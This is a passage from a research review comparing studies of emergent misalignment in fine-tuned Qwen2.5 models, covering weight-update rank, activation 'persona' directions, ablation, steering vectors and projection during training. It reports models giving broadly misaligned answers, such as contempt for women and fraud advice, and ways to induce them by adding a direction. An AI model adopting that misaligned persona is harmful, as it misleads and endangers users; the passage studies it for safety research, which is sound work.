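ΔW = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of strength. Truncating at R keeps the first R parts and discards the rest. The researcher adds this shortened update to the original weights and asks the model the same questions again.

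The rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with R and came close to the full update's rate within the tested range, which ended at R = 256. The good-advice model's rate stayed near zero at every tested R. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the misalignment from medical advice is "distributed and high-rank". The first few directions of this update were not enough to reproduce the full rate.

But truncation makes an update smaller as well as lower in rank. If a researcher keeps ten of an update's 100 equally strong directions, the result has 10% of the original squared length and about 32% of the length. The misalignment might then disappear because the update is too small. They could separate the two effects by keeping all the directions and shrinking the whole update to the same length. If the misalignment fell just as much, the gradual recovery would reflect the update's size rather than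 its number of directions.

Truncation also doesn't show what rank an adapter would need. Low-rank adapters can produce broad misalignment when trained on openly harmful advice. Nadaf trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Nadaf also notes that Rao and colleagues misaligned the same model with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, though they reported no rates. So the behaviour may be spread over many directions of the full fine-tuning update without needing that many.

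Truncating the insecure-code update was uninformative because the rate of misaligned answers rose to at most 1.5%, and it rose about as much for the model trained on secure code.

### How the activations moved

Drake and Eberstadt averaged the residual-stream activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, and used the difference as the misalignment direction, which they call the persona direction. They compared this direction with each model's average activation shift on a fixed set of prompts. For the insecure-code models, the cosine similarity was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. Under full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the activations moved slightly away from misalignment.

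These cosines are well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. But even at rank 1, where the cosine was 0.17, only about 3% (0.17²) of the average shift's squared length lay along the misalignment direction. The comparison may also favour the adapters over full fine-tuning, because the direction came from misaligned adapter models, some of which are among the models compared.

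Most of the shift was unrelated to misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the line from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. All the fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned model, including those trained on secure code, moved back towards the base model, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80. This held for both adapters and full fine-tuning. Between 56% and 64% of the squared length of each average shift therefore lay along a line that did not distinguish the misaligned models from the others.

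The negative cosine under full fine-tuning needs a similar control. Across four seeds, it averaged −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. Because these values are so close, the negative sign seems to come from the training method rather than from anything the model learned about insecure code. With adapters, the cosine was positive for insecure code and about zero for secure code.

The misalignment direction can be easier to find in activations than in weights. The medical model's activations moved much further along it than along an unrelated sentiment direction. But when Drake and Eberstadt projected the weight update onto both directions, the projection onto the misalignment direction was only 1.2 times as large as the one onto the sentiment direction.

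### Directions from different datasets

If emergent misalignment were a single direction, models trained on different harmful data should have nearly the same misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from models trained on insecure code and on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every direction varies by the same amount. This reduces similarities that arise only because a few directions dominate all activations.

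The cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Noise in the estimates cannot explain such low values, since models trained on the same insecure code with different seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

Nadaf reports much closer agreement between models. Three published adapters, for medical, financial and sports advice, shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in similar directions, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But Nadaf compared the shifts caused by fine-tuning, whereas Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned answers with aligned ones. The shifts also include any other effects of training on advice. Adapters trained on good advice would have been a stricter baseline than random ones,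 because Drake and Eberstadt's controls show that harmless training can move activations in much the same way as harmful training.

Even within one dataset, the shift can have many dimensions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activation shifts on training prompts with shifts on unrelated test prompts. They used adapters trained on insecure code or risky financial advice, on two 32B Qwen2.5 models. They then tried to rebuild each test shift from the average training shift and the k strongest principal components of the training shifts.

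At the last token of the prompt, the cosine between the rebuilt and actual shifts rose steadily with the number of components, k, and reached about 0.7 to 0.9 at k = 128. Much of the shift that fine-tuning caused on the training prompts therefore carried over to the test prompts. But the shifts did not all lie along one direction, because a single component would then have brought the cosine close to 1. At a cosine of 0.7, 128 components still miss about half of a shift's squared length.

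The match also depended on the prompt. In the middle layer, shifts were easier to rebuild for prompts whose original activations lay closer to the main directions of the training prompts. Closeness to random directions did not predict this. Zhang and colleagues did not make the same comparison for a model trained on harmless data, so their result describes how adapter training generalises and may not be specific to misalignment.

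### Removing and transplanting the direction

Drake and Eberstadt removed the medical model's own misalignment direction from a band of layers, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the insecure-code model's misalignment direction did not reduce the rate either, although it partly overlaps with the medical model's direction.

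The result also depends on where a researcher removes the direction. Removing it at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, but the model became less coherent, which may explain some of the further drop. Nadaf describes a similar pattern in earlier work by Soligo and colleagues. In that work, removing one direction at a single layer cut a model's rate from 17% to 4%, and removing it at every layer cut the rate to 0.25%. One direction can therefore account for about half of the misalignment in one test and nearly all of it in another.

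According to Nadaf, the write direction of a rank-one adapter in the same earlier work was nearly orthogonal to the direction that separates misaligned from aligned activations, with a cosine of only 0.04. The adapter still caused misalignment, probably because later layers changed the direction of its effect on the activations.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a misalignment direction is enough to cause misaligned answers. They took the direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another model that had not had the same fine-tuning. Across three seeds, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth seed because its source model gave only one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction. In a larger run with 2,000 answers, the rate was 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% with nothing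 added.

The transplanted direction had a clear but small effect. The rate is well below the 10.4% from the rank-1 adapters, though the recipient was a different model and the rate also depends on the strength of the vector. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the base model contains the direction but cannot turn it into coherent misaligned answers. This is hard to reconcile with the larger run, in which the base model received the direction and gave 71 misaligned answers.

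Nadaf obtained a much stronger effect by adding one direction at each of three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation, 45.4% of answers were misaligned and 98% were still coherent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Only 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, so adding the vectors produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. Adding one direction at each of a few layers can therefore be enough to cause misalignment.

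### Steering vectors from single-layer adapters

The replication with single-layer adapters is another example of partial sufficiency. The researchers used the insecure-code data to train separate adapters on layers 21, 31, 41 and 51 of the 64-layer model. The adapters at layers 21 and 41 caused the most misalignment, the one at layer 31 caused less, and the one at layer 51 caused almost none.

They then measured the shift at the adapted layer for each token of an unrelated text. The shifts were closer to a single direction for the rank-32 adapters than for the rank-4 adapters, despite the higher maximum rank of the rank-32 updates. The layer-51 adapter's shifts were also very similar in direction, yet neither that adapter nor the vector taken from it made the model noticeably misaligned. A dominant direction of shift was therefore not a sign that an adapter had produced the behaviour.

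For the other three layers, the researchers averaged the shifts that agreed most closely and added the result to the original model. This produced similar kinds of misaligned answers, including contempt for women and advice to make money through fraud. But they had to multiply the vectors by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. When steered strongly enough to match the adapters' misalignment, the models were less coherent than those with adapters.

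Such large multipliers make it doubtful that the vectors work the same way as the adapters. An adapter's shift may be larger on the test questions than on the unrelated text, but a factor of 150 would be very large. The averaging may also have discarded the parts of the shift that matter most. The comparison relied mainly on plots of alignment and coherence scores, so it doesn't show precisely how much of the behaviour each vector recovered.

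### Projection and steering during training

The two studies seem to disagree about interventions during training. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%. Nadaf removed a subspace from the activations, which lowered the rate from 27.7% to zero.

Nadaf found the subspace before any fine-tuning by running the original model on the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the writer as reckless and once after an instruction that described the writer as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. The subspace consists of the strongest directions of these differences, up to four at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

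For a single unit vector v, projection removes the activation's component along v, while steering away from v subtracts a fixed amount from that component. Suppose the component is 3 and the fixed amount is 10. Projection sets the component to 0, while steering lowers it to −7. If training then raises the component before intervention from 3 to 13, projection still sets it to 0, but steering lowers it only to 3, its value before training. The model can therefore undo the steering by learning to write more strongly along v.

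Projection and steering also affect the gradients differently. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the changed activation. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers is g − (v · g)v under projection and g under steering. Projection therefore blocks the signal to write along v at that point, while steering leaves it intact. If the researcher switches off the steering after training, the model keeps the extra component it learned. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation, in which training compensates for the steering and the model ends up relying on the direction more.

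The rate rose to 37.8% in one seed with steering at half strength, and to between 48.0% and 51.2% in three seeds at full strength. With random directions, it was 15.5% to 19.4%, no higher than without steering. Steering *towards* misalignment during training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment at 7B, although adding such a direction to an already trained model can do so.

The results are compatible because projection and steering are different operations. Projection during training reduced misalignment in both studies. When Drake and Eberstadt used it while training rank-32 adapters for a 32B model on insecure code, the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Projecting out a random direction left the rate at 4.4%.

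It is less certain that the operation alone explains the difference. Nadaf argues that it does, since ablation also reduced misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model. But they ablated that model after training, so the result doesn't show what projection during training would have done. The two studies also used different data, model sizes and training methods, and Nadaf removed a subspace at three layers instead of steering along one direction.

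Drake and Eberstadt suggest another explanation, that removing the direction works when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when it is obvious, as in medical advice. Nadaf's result counts against the broadest version of this idea, because risky financial advice is openly harmful and projection still prevented misalignment. But Nadaf used adapters, while Drake and Eberstadt used full fine-tuning for the medical advice. Running both interventions on the same 7B model, with the same medical data and full fine-tuning, would settle whether the choice of intervention explains the different results.

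### What the subspace accounts for

When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already fine-tuned model, the misalignment rate fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%, so Nadaf's zero does not mean that the subspace contains all of the misalignment. The subspace may be necessary for the behaviour to form during training, while the trained model has other ways to express it. Removal after training may also be a weaker intervention.

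The loss of the narrow behaviour, reckless financial advice, is also hard to interpret. Nadaf scored this behaviour with the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all answers more aligned would have made it disappear. Drake and Eberstadt's projection preserved more of the narrow behaviour. After the projection, their model wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% after projecting out a random direction.

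The random control in Nadaf's study is also incomplete. The model's activations had much larger components in the tested subspace than in the random one, and Nadaf did not try removing another subspace where the components were equally large.

The results for weight updates differ from those for activations. In the published adapters, the part of the update that wrote along Nadaf's subspace made up only 0.3% of the total size, and deleting it did not reduce misalignment. Blocking weight changes along the subspace during training had no effect either. Yet when Nadaf allowed the weights to change *only* along it, 11.5% of answers were still misaligned. Writing along these directions can therefore produce some of the behaviour, but it was not necessary in ordinary training. Earlier components can write in other directions, and later layers can convert the result into a shift along the subspace.

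### Similar misbehaviour from different updates

This case supports the claim that both low-rank and high-rank weight updates can lead to broad misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, and that one activation direction can account for part of it. It does not show that emergent misalignment is a single direction, because the medical model still gave misaligned answers after ablation, and the directions found with different datasets overlapped only weakly.

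The main comparison between low and high rank is confounded by a difference in training data. Drake and Eberstadt's low-rank examples used insecure code, while their clearest high-rank example used medical advice. They did not train low-rank adapters on the medical data. Nadaf's adapters partly fill this gap, but with a smaller model and a different evaluation. A sweep from rank 1 to full fine-tuning on the same medical data would separate the effect of rank from that of the dataset.

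The results may not extend to other model families either. In Gemma-2-27B, training on insecure code increased the rate of insecure code from about 10% to 21%, but only 1.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% in the control. OpenAI researchers found broad misalignment in GPT-4o after full fine-tuning on insecure code, whereas the same combination had almost no such effect in Qwen2.5-32B. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across seeds.

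Several of the most informative experiments used only one training seed, including the rank sweep, the truncation of the medical update, the ablation of the medical model and the projection during insecure-code training. The steering reversal and Nadaf's projection each used three seeds but only one model. More seeds would show how stable the rates are, and repeating the interventions in other model families would show whether the direction plays a similar role there.
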